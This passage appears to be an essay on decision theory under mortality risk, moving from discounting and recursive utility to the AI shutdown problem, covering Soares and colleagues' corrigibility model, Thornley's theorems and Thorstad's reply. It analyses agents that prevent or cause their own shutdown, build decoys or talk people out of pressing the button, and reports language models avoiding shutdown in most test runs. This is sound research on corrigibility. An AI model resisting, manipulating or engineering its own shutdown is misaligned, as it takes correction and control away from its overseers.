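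Halevy considers an agent who updates her chances of survival by the ordinary rules of probability. He proves that she keeps to her plans if and only if her pure time preference shrinks benefits by the same factor for every year of delay. The economist Robert Strotz had proved this in the 1950s for a model without uncertainty. Halevy's result holds however the death rate changes over a lifetime. If her risk doubles at eighty, for example, that gives her no reason to change her plan, because she knew about the increase when she made it.

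Artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning usually have a fixed discount factor too. We can read it as the chance that the agent will still be running at the next step. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a more general form of discounting from seven axioms, which include independence and a version of dynamic consistency. In this form, the factor can vary with the agent's state and action, and can sometimes exceed 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. A probability of survival can't exceed 1, so a factor above 1 can't reflect only the risk of termination.

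### When she doesn't know the death rate

People often choose $100 today over $110 in four weeks, but $110 in thirty weeks over $100 in twenty-six. They seem more impatient about a delay that starts now than about an equal delay that starts later. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, and many take it as evidence that people will abandon their plans as the dates approach.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, suggested that risk could explain the pattern. A known, constant death rate produces a fixed discount factor. But suppose the woman doesn't know her death rate λ, and her probabilities for it follow an exponential distribution with a mean of k, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. Her chance of surviving t years is the average of the survival curves for all possible rates:

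∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. With k = 0.1, her chance of surviving is 1/2 for ten years, 1/3 for twenty and 1/4 for thirty. The first ten years halve the value of a reward, the next ten take off a third, and the ten after that take off a quarter. The curve flattens because, if she lives that long, her death rate was probably low.

*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that this explanation involves no dislike of waiting. Sozou's agent just maximises expected reward.

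Suppose she can have either $100 in year 10 or $170 in year 20. Today she values these at $50 and about $57, so she plans to wait for the $170. In year 10, the $170 is still ten years away. If she applied her original discount curve again, she would value it at $85 and switch to the $100.

But she has now survived for ten years, which is evidence of a low death rate. Updating lowers the mean of her distribution from 0.1 to 0.1/(1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.05. Her chance of surviving another ten years is therefore 1/(1 + 0.05 × 10) = 2/3. The later reward is worth about $113, so she still waits.

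She used the same factor of 2/3 at the start, when the chance of reaching year 20 was 1/3 and the chance of reaching year 10 was 1/2. In general, her factor between years s and t is (1 + ks)/(1 + kt), whether she works it out today or in year s. If she forgot to update, a trader could charge her a fee to swap the $100 for the $170 today, and another fee to swap back in year 10. She would lose money because of her mistake about probability, not because of whether she satisfies independence.

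Dasgupta and Maskin make a stronger claim about Sozou's model in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, using an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, someone plans to spend seven painful hours on her tax return on April 1, because it would take eight hours on April 15. As April 1 approaches, she is tempted to put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that under Sozou's model she should become more determined to do it on April 1. The chore might have gone away, for instance if Congress had repealed the tax laws. Since the chore remains, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it will ever go away, and so discount the later date less.

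The fall in her estimate doesn't strengthen her preference, because the choice between the two dates matters only if the chore still exists on April 1. In February she should therefore already have used the estimate she would have on reaching that date. Dasgupta and Maskin themselves use this reasoning when they explain Sozou's result. Halevy and Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, both conclude that Sozou's agent is dynamically consistent, and the constant factor of 2/3 supports that conclusion.

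These authors all agree that Sozou's model doesn't explain why people procrastinate. Dasgupta and Maskin trace the confusion to two uses of the term "hyperbolic discounting". Sozou compares two choices made on the same day, one about the near future and one about the distant future. Strotz, O'Donoghue and Rabin study one choice that a person reconsiders as time passes.

Human death rates are also unlikely to produce Sozou's curve, since they rise with age after childhood. Halevy answers with an idea from demography. People differ in frailty and don't know their own, so surviving another year is some evidence that a person is robust. If this evidence outweighs the effect of ageing, the woman will discount distant years less steeply than near ones and still keep to her plans.

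### Changing one's mind for a good reason

Saito states the general result. Suppose a reward today is certain, and the chance of receiving a promised reward falls steadily towards zero as its date gets further away. Then an agent who satisfies independence never reverses a choice between two dated rewards as time passes.

Dasgupta and Maskin get a reversal under expected utility by making the payoff date uncertain. Their example is a blackbird that can watch only one bush at a time, while crows may eat the fruit first. In a simplified version, raspberries are worth 10 and will be ripe in two days. Blackberries are worth 12 and will be ripe tomorrow with probability 1/2, or in four days otherwise. The crows have a 10% chance of coming each day.

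At first, the raspberries are worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the bird. The blackberries are worth 1/2 × 0.9 × 12 + 1/2 × 0.9⁴ × 12 ≈ 9.3, so it watches the blackberries. If no crows have come by the next day and the blackberries aren't ripe, they are worth only 0.9³ × 12 ≈ 8.7, while the raspberries are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the bird moves to the raspberries.

This is a change of preference without dynamic inconsistency. The bird's best plan at the start, worth about 9.5, was to watch the blackberries for a day and move if they weren't ripe. It has since learned that they won't ripen early, so it moves as planned.

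### When she violates independence

In Sozou's model, the woman learns about her death rate by surviving. Suppose instead that the rate is constant and she knows it, so that surviving teaches her nothing. In 2008 Halevy proposed that such an agent may still change her mind if she violates independence. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, write his formula for the value of a series of benefits c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on as

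U = u(c₀) + g(1 − r) × δu(c₁) + g((1 − r)²) × δ²u(c₂) + …

where r is the chance of death in each period and g turns a probability of survival into a weight. If g leaves probabilities unchanged, this is Yaari's case.

Let r be 10%, δ be 1 and g(p) be p/(2 − p), the weight we used for the roulette player who would pay extra for certain survival. The woman again chooses between $100 and $121 one period later:

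| When she evaluates | $100 at the earlier date | $121 at the later date | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period before the earlier date | 0.818 × 100 ≈ 81.8 | 0.681 × 121 ≈ 82.4 | Wait |
| At the earlier date | 100 | 0.818 × 121 ≈ 99.0 | Take $100 |

She plans to wait, but takes the $100 when she can have it at once. Like the patient with the two drugs, she changes her mind once the smaller prize is certain, but for this to happen she only has to live through an ordinary period, not an operation.

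A sophisticated chooser would foresee this and pay to commit herself to waiting. She would accept about $120.20 instead of $121 at the later date, because beforehand she values that reduced payment as much as the $100 she would otherwise take.

The loss can be much greater when she has to decide again every period. Suppose she has $100 in an account that grows by 21% each period. She can withdraw the money whenever she likes, up to the tenth period. If she dies first, she gets nothing, and she doesn't care who does. Here is how the three kinds of chooser do, judged by her preferences at the start:

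| Chooser | When she withdraws | Amount | Chance of living to receive it | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Period 10 | $673 | 35% | 142 |
| Naive | Period 8 | $459 | 43% | 126 |
| Sophisticated | At once | $100 | 100% | 100 |

The best plan at the start is to leave the money for all ten periods, and the resolute chooser follows it. The naive chooser intends to do the same and waits while at least three periods remain, but with two left she would rather have the money now.

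The sophisticated chooser reasons backward. In period 9 she would take the money, because one more period of growth isn't worth the loss of certainty. Waiting in period 8 would therefore get her only one more period of growth, so she would take the money then too. The same argument applies to every earlier period, so she withdraws $100 at once, although she would rather wait the full ten periods.

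Foresight let the roulette player avoid the plan she ranked worst, but it leads this woman to a worse result than naivety does. Binmore's objection to backward induction doesn't help her. Withdrawing the money ends the problem, so Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's reply applies.

A woman who maximises expected utility, with dollars as utility, never faces this conflict. Each period of waiting multiplies her expected utility by 1.21 × 0.9 = 1.089, so she waits until the end whether or not she looks ahead.

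### How closely risk and time are linked

Halevy had also claimed a converse, that we can infer from an agent's impatience whether its attitude to risk follows a general pattern called the common ratio effect. In this effect, reducing all the chances by the same proportion moves people towards the larger, less likely prize. Halevy held that an agent shows the effect if and only if it is most impatient about delays that start now.

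Saito, in *Strotz Meets Allais*, a comment published in 2011, refuted the claim with the weighting function

g(p) = √p / (√p + √(1 − p))²

An agent with these weights is most impatient about the present, because it values certainty highly. But when chances are already small, reducing them further can make it less patient. Given a 2% chance of $100 or a 1% chance of $133.50, with dollars again as utility, it scores the options 11.05 and 11.13 and chooses the larger prize. If both chances are halved, the scores are 8.34 and 8.27, so it chooses the smaller prize.

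Saito then proposed that being most impatient about the present is equivalent to the certainty effect, which is the common ratio effect restricted to cases where one of the original options is certain. This equivalence also failed in Halevy's model, where time moves in whole periods. Saito later acknowledged that his proof had assumed continuous time.

Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito trace the problem to Halevy's definition of impatience, which compared only delays of a single period. An agent can satisfy this definition without favouring certainty when the delays are longer. A definition that covers delays of every length does imply a slightly weaker form of the certainty effect.

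Chakraborty and colleagues study a continuous-time model in which an agent faces a constant risk and discounts future rewards only because of that risk. They prove that the agent satisfies independence for lotteries with a single prize if and only if it never reverses a choice between two dated rewards.

The proof works by choosing dates to match probabilities. Take the person who prefers $1 million for sure to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. At a constant death rate of 0.1 a year, she has a 2/3 chance of surviving about four years and a 1/3 chance of surviving about eleven. So she would rather have $3 million in eleven years than $1 million in four. If she survives the four years, the $1 million is certain and her chance of living to receive the $3 million is 1/2, so she takes the $1 million. Since the chance of survival takes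 every value between 1 and 0 as time passes, we can find dates like these for any violation.

A constant risk of death and two suitable dates are therefore enough for a mortal agent's violation of independence to show up, even if no kidnapper or clever trader arranges the choices. The theorem assumes separability, so it doesn't apply to an agent that takes into account the risks it has already survived, as Machina proposes.

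### What experiments show

If people are impatient because only the present is certain, they should become more patient when an immediate reward is also uncertain. The psychologists Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma tested this in 1995, in an experiment that Chakraborty and colleagues cite. They divided participants into six groups and gave each group one choice between 100 and 110 Dutch guilders. This is the share who chose the earlier, smaller payment:

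| Chance of receiving the chosen payment | 100 now or 110 in 4 weeks | 100 in 26 weeks or 110 in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 54% | 25% |
| 50% | 39% | 33% |

When the payments were certain, far more people chose the earlier one if it was immediate than if it was delayed, but this difference almost disappeared when each payment had a 50% chance of being made. A simple taste for having money now doesn't explain this, because someone who prefers 100 guilders now to 110 in four weeks should also prefer a 50% chance of the first to a 50% chance of the second.

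The weights from our example fit these results quite well if we add a 5% risk of losing the money every four weeks. When the payments are certain, 100 now scores higher than 110 in four weeks (100 to 99.5), but 110 in thirty weeks scores higher than 100 in twenty-six (56.7 to 55.8). When each payment has a 50% chance, 110 in four weeks scores higher than 100 now (34.3 to 33.3). At 90%, 100 now scores 81.8 and 110 in four weeks scores 82.1, and the participants were almost evenly split between them.

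The participants can't have been thinking of death, though, because a 5% risk every four weeks would kill about half of them within a year. More plausibly, they doubted whether the experimenters would pay. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people treat uncertain promises, and only indirectly about how they treat the risk of death.

Each participant also chose only once, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would change their mind. Halevy wrote in 2005 that every experiment of this kind he knew of took place at a single point in time.

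Later evidence is mixed. Saito reports that Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin (2011) found a strong correlation between how people distort probabilities and how quickly their impatience declines with delay, but Dean and Ortoleva (2015) found no such relationship. Even a strong correlation would not identify the cause. Saito notes that the attraction of certainty might make people impatient, or that temptation might cause both the attraction and the impatience.

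### Keeping plans by giving up reduction

Halevy's agent changes her mind because she first multiplies out her chances of survival, as reduction requires, and then weights the result. She could instead evaluate each period's risk separately, starting with the last, an approach called recursive utility. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) traces it to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who studied it without uncertainty, and to David Kreps and Evan Porteus, who extended it to lotteries that resolve over time.

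A recursive agent values a plan by combining what it gets today with the certainty equivalent of the rest, which is the sure value that would be as good as the uncertain future. The agent calculates the value at each later node first, and at the earlier node it uses only those values to assess the future.

This guarantees dynamic consistency. Haskell's axiom for it requires that if one continuation will seem at least as good as another whatever happens next, the agent already finds it at least as good today. The agent gives up reduction, but it satisfies separability because it never looks at other branches. In Kreps and Porteus's theory, it also satisfies independence for lotteries that resolve at the same time.

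Suppose a woman will consume 4 tomorrow. The day after, she will consume 12 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. She adds consumption over time, and her certainty equivalent for a lottery is the square of the expected square root. The value of her plan depends on when she learns the result:

- If the coin lands before she consumes anything, she faces an even chance of a total of 16 or 4. This is worth (1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 2)² = 9.
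- If it lands after tomorrow's consumption, she first gets 4 for certain, and then an even chance of 12 or nothing. This is worth 4 + (1/2 × √12)² = 7.

The chances of each stream of consumption are the same in both cases. She would still give up half a unit tomorrow, and another half if the coin lands heads, to have it tossed early, because an even chance of 15 or 3.5 is worth about 8.2. She can't use the news, and she consumes less however the coin lands. If she says that waiting in suspense is unpleasant, then suspense belongs in the description of her final outcomes, and she may not have needed to give up reduction.

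### Death in a recursive model

In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin gave recursive utility the form that economists use most:

V = [(1 − β)c^(1−ρ) + β × CE^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ))

where c is today's consumption, β is the weight on the future, and ρ measures how much the agent dislikes uneven consumption over time. CE is the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value:

CE = (expected value of V^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

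Here γ measures risk aversion. The coin example used γ = 1/2, but economists who study saving and share prices often use values well above 1.

This causes trouble when the agent can die. Let γ be 2, so that the certainty equivalent is 1 divided by the expected value of 1/V. Suppose the future is worth 100 if she lives, and she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying:

| Value of death | Certainty equivalent of her future |
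|---|---|
| 1 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 |

If death has a value of 0, its reciprocal is infinite, and any chance of death makes the whole future worthless. She then has no reason to prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying to a 99% chance. If ρ is below 1, she values only today's consumption and spends everything she has. If ρ is above 1, today's consumption doesn't matter to her either, because a worthless future reduces the value of any plan to 0.

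She could give death a small positive value instead, perhaps for what she leaves her heirs, but the results in the table depend almost entirely on that value. Leaving out the term for death doesn't work either. With a 10% risk of death, she would value her future at 1/(0.9/100) ≈ 111, even though it is worth only 100 if she lives. The risk would make her better off, because for γ above 1, omitting the term amounts to treating death as infinitely good.

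Economists have tried several other remedies. In a 2013 model of health and investment, Julien Hugonnier, Florian Pelgrin and Pascal St-Amour use separate measures of aversion to financial risk and to the risk of death, and keep the second below 1. In a 2017 paper on the value of life, Juan Carlos Córdoba and Marla Ripoll keep a single measure of risk aversion and require it to be below 1, while ρ can be higher. Antoine Bommier and his co-authors replace the power in the certainty equivalent with an exponential:

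CE = −(1/k) × ln(expected value of e^(−kV))

With this formula, death can have any finite value, including 0. Here is how the remedies compare, with made-up settings of γ = 1/2 for death, γ = 2 for Hugonnier and co-authors' financial risk, and k = 0.02:

| Approach | 90% chance of a future worth 100, otherwise death | Even chance of a future worth 50 or 150 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 for every risk | 0 | 75 |
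| Hugonnier and co-authors | 81 | 75 |
| Córdoba and Ripoll | 81 | 93 |
| Bommier and co-authors | 75 | 78 |

In Córdoba and Ripoll's model, a 90% chance of survival multiplies the value of the future by 0.9² = 0.81, so mortality again acts as a discount factor, though a steeper one than Yaari's. But their agent must also have fairly low aversion to financial risk. Hugonnier and co-authors avoid this restriction, but their agent's attitude to a risk depends on its source as well as on how good or bad its results are. A fall in the value of her future from 100 to nearly nothing counts differently depending on whether the market or an illness causes it.

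A more general argument also supports the exponential form. It seems reasonable that an agent should find one plan at least as good as another if it gives a stream of consumption at least as good in every state of the world, but some recursive agents don't. Haskell notes that Bommier and colleagues found this requirement rules out most ways of calculating a certainty equivalent. The exponential form meets the requirement. In a later model of saving, Bommier and co-authors found that greater risk aversion makes people save less, because an early death is less of a loss to someone who has already enjoyed her money.

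These formulas also lead to very different choices about large prizes. Suppose the woman on her deathbed values each ticket from the devil at the number of years of life it offers, and death at 0. With γ = 1/2, her formula squares the chance that a ticket works, so like Siniscalchi's agent she makes all 50,000 trades. With the exponential formula and k = 0.02, the third trade gives her a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years, which is worth about 290 years for certain. The fourth would give her a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years, worth only about 276 years for certain, so she stops at three.

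## Theorems about agents that can be shut down

The patient hoped to survive her operation, and no one else had a reason to stop her. But the people who run an artificial agent may want to shut it down precisely when it is pursuing the wrong goal. The shutdown problem, as *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines it, is to design an agent that lets them do so. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should neither prevent nor cause the press, and should otherwise do its job well. Any new agents it builds should also obey the button.

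In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises expected utility and works backwards from the last step. If the programmers press the button, the agent gets a utility of c for shutting down and less for anything else. If they don't, its utility depends on how well it does its job.

In a hypothetical case, an agent's job is worth 10 units of value if no one presses its shutdown button. The chance of a press is 40% if the agent does not interfere with the button. The agent can give up 1 unit of value to either lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 100%.

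| Utility of shutting down (c) | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 5.0 | Prevent |
| 8 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 8.0 | Leave |
| 12 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 12.0 | Cause |

The agent leaves the button alone only if c is between 7 and 10. If interfering carried no penalty, c would have to be exactly 10. Soares and colleagues point out that setting c correctly at the start isn't enough. If the agent then wins a lottery that makes its job worth 1,000, shutting down for 10 becomes worse than continuing to work.

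### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

One proposal adjusts the utility of shutting down for each action, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. The agent then values an action by how well its job would go if no one pressed the button, and it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

But this is the rule of the woman who considered only the outcomes in which she survived, and it fails in a similar way. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so building the arm is worth 10 under this rule. The agent therefore builds the arm and is shut down whenever the coin lands tails.

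It also has no reason to keep its shutdown effective. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

### Thornley's setting

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. The theorems use lotteries over whole trajectories, with probabilities given by the agent's own beliefs.

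In the First Theorem, the agent can choose Prevent, Leave or Cause. Leave gives humans full control of the button. Prevent makes a press less likely than Leave does, and Cause makes it more likely. We can keep the chances of a press at 10%, 40% and 100% respectively, although the theorem holds for any three chances in increasing order.

The actions affect only these chances. After a press, the agent shuts down immediately and makes no more choices. Otherwise it continues, with the same prospects whichever action it took.

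The theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available. Despite the name, this is not the independence axiom.
- Backward Induction: the agent works out which lottery each action gives it by predicting what it would choose or get at the next step.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause.
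- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it doesn't mind if probability moves from one to the other.
- Transitivity: the same condition as in expected utility theory.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X, with Y otherwise.

The third condition allows the agent to care a great deal about whether someone presses the button. It only requires that the agent not care whether it tried to interfere, apart from the effects of trying.

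Let P stand for what the agent expects if the button is pressed, and U for what it expects if the button is not pressed. According to the First Theorem, an agent that satisfies all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U.

### The proof

Suppose the agent prefers U to P. Each trajectory includes the agent's past actions, so each lottery has three slightly different versions, which we can label by action.

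1. By Backward Induction, Prevent is a 10% chance of P(Prevent) and a 90% chance of U(Prevent). Leave is a 40% chance of P(Leave) and a 60% chance of U(Leave). Cause is P(Cause) for certain.
2. The three versions of P differ only in which action the agent took. By the two indifference conditions, it is indifferent between them, and likewise between the three versions of U.
3. By Transitivity, if it prefers one version of U to the matching version of P, it prefers U(Leave) to P(Leave).
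4. By Better Chances, it prefers a 90% chance of U(Leave), with P(Leave) otherwise, to a 60% chance. The 60% chance is what it gets from Leave.
5. Replacing U(Leave) with U(Prevent) and P(Leave) with P(Prevent) makes no difference to the agent, so the 90% chance is as good as Prevent. It therefore prefers Prevent to Leave, and by the same reasoning it prefers Prevent to Cause.

Thornley assumes that the agent never takes an action if it prefers another available action, so it chooses Prevent. If it prefers P to U, the reverse argument applies.

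The proof doesn't require P to be a shutdown. If the button turned on a light instead, an agent that preferred the dark would try to stop anyone from pressing it. Shutdown matters because an agent with a job to do is likely to have a preference about it. It also simplifies step 1, since the agent makes no choices after a press and there are none to predict. Binmore's worry about predicting behaviour after an irrational move doesn't apply here, because the setting guarantees that the agent's prospects don't depend on which action it took.

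### How much of independence the proof uses

Better Chances follows from independence. Prevent and Leave both give the agent at least a 60% chance of U and a 10% chance of P. They differ only in the remaining 30%, which is U under Prevent and P under Leave. Independence lets us ignore the 70% they share, so the agent prefers Prevent exactly when it prefers U to P.

The other condition about lotteries follows in the same way. Suppose the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and compare these two lotteries:

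- 10% X, 40% Y and 50% Z
- 30% X, 20% Y and 50% Z

The two lotteries share 10% X, 20% Y and 50% Z. The remaining 20% is Y in one and X in the other, so the agent is indifferent between them by the form of independence that applies to "at least as good as".

The two conditions don't imply independence, though. A counterexample is the woman who judged options only by the outcomes in which she survives, if she also breaks ties by her chance of survival and ranks certain death last. She still violates independence, but she satisfies Better Chances, because raising the chance of the better lottery raises either her average payoff if she lives or, when that is tied, her chance of living. She is indifferent only between lotteries with the same chance of survival and the same average payoff if she lives. Replacing one with the other inside a larger lottery therefore changes nothing she cares about,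 so she satisfies the other condition too.

Her preferences violate continuity, since she prefers any chance of living with a payoff of 2 to a certain payoff of 1. A theorem published in 1953 by the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor implies that an agent that satisfies completeness and continuity as well as Thornley's conditions must also satisfy independence. So the First Theorem covers more agents than expected utility theory does, but the additional ones all violate completeness or continuity.

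We can extend the result slightly by dropping one condition. If the agent's final outcomes leave out its attempts to interfere, the three versions of P are the same lottery, and so are the three versions of U. Better Chances alone then does what the two conditions did together. It requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them, a property called betweenness. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) credits Eddie Dekel and Soo Hong Chew with theories that use betweenness in place of independence. If we draw lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle and join those that an agent finds equally good, betweenness makes the lines straight, and independence also makes them parallel.

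Some alternatives to expected utility violate even betweenness. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) criticizes Buchak's risk-weighted theory for this, since it can require an agent to care whether a coin decides between two options it finds equally good. Such theories are called rank-dependent because an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the others. Siniscalchi's agent, which squares probabilities, follows a theory of this kind.

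Suppose this agent gives shutting down now a utility of 1. If it keeps running, it has an even chance of succeeding, with a utility of 4.4, or of failing, with a utility of 0. Running for certain scores 1.1, so it prefers U to P. But this is how it scores the three actions:

| Action | Chance of a press | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 0.991 |
| Leave | 40% | 0.796 |
| Cause | 100% | 1 |

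This agent would rather keep running, but it presses its own button because no other option has a certain outcome. The First Theorem is therefore false for this agent, but the agent still fails to choose Leave as its designers intended. An agent that prefers some mixtures to both of their components might choose Leave, but only if the probability that humans would press the button were close to the probability it preferred.

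### Why a useful agent usually has a preference

Perhaps designers could avoid the First Theorem by building an agent that has no preference between U and P. The Second Theorem shows that this is rarely possible if the agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, Completeness implies that it is indifferent between them. Transitivity then implies that anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and anything worse than X is also worse than Y.

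Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its trajectory can be short or long, and it can find between 0 and 5 facts in either case. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least between trajectories of the same length.

There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with two. It must then prefer a long trajectory with three facts to the short one, and the short one to a long trajectory with one fact. Each short trajectory can therefore tie with at most one long trajectory, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs can be ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30. If trajectories could have 0 to 99 facts, at most 100 of 10,000 pairs could be ties.

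An agent that counts facts and ignores how long it runs has the maximum number of ties, but this doesn't make it safe. Although it doesn't value running for its own sake, it will choose Prevent whenever running longer would let it find one more fact.

The theorem doesn't determine which pairs the agent will face at the button. An agent could have a preference in 30 pairs and, by luck, face only the 6 in which it has none. But designers can't easily arrange this, because a single extra fact can break a tie.

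Designers could make the agent less discriminating, but this would also make it less useful. According to Thornley, the kind of compensation that Stuart Armstrong proposed and Soares and colleagues examined violates Option Set Independence. Thornley is also exploring agents that violate Completeness. Such agents can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them.

### Giving up facts to keep running

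So far, interfering with the button has required no time or energy. In practice it takes both, and the agent could have spent them on its job, which might be a reason to leave the button alone. The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes give up a lot of time and energy to interfere with the button.

The theorem again assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. It also assumes that the agent cares only about when someone presses the button and how much it achieves at each step. We can then write a trajectory as a list. For example, (50, shutdown) means that the agent finds 50 facts at the first step and shuts down at the second.

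Thornley supposes that a reasonably useful agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, so it prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, 0, shutdown). If it also considers a step with no facts just as good as having already shut down, then (50, 0, shutdown) is as good as (50, shutdown). By Transitivity, it prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown). It is then willing to give up all 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown at the second step and find 101 facts instead.

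The general proof doesn't need the assumption about a step with no facts. Suppose the agent ranks three trajectories in which it continues after the second step in the same way:

(0, 202, …) is better than (50, 101, …), which is better than (100, 0, …)

By Completeness, (50, shutdown) must rank somewhere relative to the middle one. There are two possibilities, and both hold if the agent is indifferent:

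- The middle trajectory is at least as good as (50, shutdown). Then (0, 202, …) is better than (50, shutdown), so the agent will give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutting down.
- (50, shutdown) is at least as good as the middle trajectory. Then it is better than (100, 0, …), so the agent will give up 50 facts at the first step to be shut down.

This argument compares trajectories without uncertainty, so it uses neither independence nor backward induction. In practice, an attempt to prevent shutdown might fail. If the agent maximises the expected number of facts and is otherwise certain to shut down, it will give up 50 facts for a chance at 101 whenever its attempt has more than about a 49.5% chance of success.

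An impatient agent would give up fewer facts. If a fact found one step later counts for only 90% as much, the agent will give up as many as 90 facts now to find 101 at the next step. If it counts for 10% as much, the limit is 10. But that agent would also rather find 11 facts now than 101 at the next step, so it isn't much use for long projects. Thornley thinks the approach is promising only if humans can always ensure that the agent would have to give up more to interfere than it is willing to.

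Designers could also train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, so that it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley worries that an agent that learns not to block the button may still build a decoy, or talk people out of pressing it, because training taught it to avoid particular tricks rather than interference in general. A dislike strong enough for every situation in training may also be too weak when the agent later finds an unusually good opportunity.

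### What a shutdown request changes

In the First Theorem's setting, there is a button, but no one asks the agent to stop. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that a request can change the result. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to.

Thorstad is interested in shutdowns that would prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He therefore drops the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown, since we might want it to do so in such a case.

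A request to stop can change the agent's preference by changing its beliefs. Suppose the agent values finishing its job at 10, shutting down at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and thinks that carrying on has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Carrying on has an expected value of about 9, so the agent prefers U to P. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate of that chance to 2%, the expected value falls to about −10, and it prefers P.

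The theorem still applies to this agent, and all six conditions can still hold, but the agent now chooses Cause instead of Prevent. Thornley would see this as a different kind of failure, while Thorstad may see it as the behavior we want.

The argument needs an agent that cares about the harm and treats the request as evidence of it. An agent that cares only about facts learns from the request that humans are more likely to press the button. If their chance of pressing it rises from 40% to 95%, the agent has even more to gain from Prevent. Soares and colleagues described an agent that cares about people but still wouldn't listen. It wants to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction but is uncertain how. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

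A request also becomes part of every trajectory that the agent compares. An agent that respects human wishes may care a great deal whether it touched the button after someone had asked it to stop, even if it may not care when no one had asked. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation then fails, so the agent is no longer indifferent between the versions of P and U in step 2 of the proof. It can prefer to keep running and still leave the button alone.

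An agent like this can satisfy independence because its final outcomes include its own past, as they did for the roulette player who valued never having faced a loaded gun. Whether it interferes depends on how much it minds interfering. Suppose it values running at 10 and shutting down at 0, and interfering after a request lowers the value by d whatever happens next. Prevent is worth 9 − d and Leave is worth 6, so it leaves the button alone if d is more than 3. If running is worth 1,000, d has to be more than 300. This is Thornley's second doubt about training, which also applies to respect for human wishes.

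Making d infinite would cause the same problem as treating death as infinitely bad, because the agent would sacrifice any amount of useful work to make it slightly less likely that it had interfered. Soares and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that has to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

Thorstad does not challenge the decision-theoretic conditions, though he notes that others reject some of them. He restates Better Chances in a weaker form, on which a higher chance of something at least as good is itself at least as good. An agent that satisfies only the weaker form could prefer U to P and still be indifferent between Prevent and Leave, so Thornley's proof needs the original. This doesn't affect Thorstad's objection, which is about what the agent believes and cares about once someone has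 asked it to stop.

The theorem therefore still describes how an agent with certain preferences would act, but it doesn't show whether an agent will keep those preferences when people warn it of a catastrophe. Thorstad thinks that anyone who uses the theorem to argue that such an agent would be hard to shut down must also argue that it would be badly confused about human wishes or largely indifferent to them. Thornley argues that it is hard to build an agent that always does what we want, but an agent can fall short of that and still stop when someone urgently asks it to.

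The evidence on real systems is limited. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions also told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over every other lowered its rate to 2%. No one would have come to serious harm if the models had kept going, so the experiment doesn't test how they would respond to a warning of catastrophe.

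## Agents with no preference about how long they run

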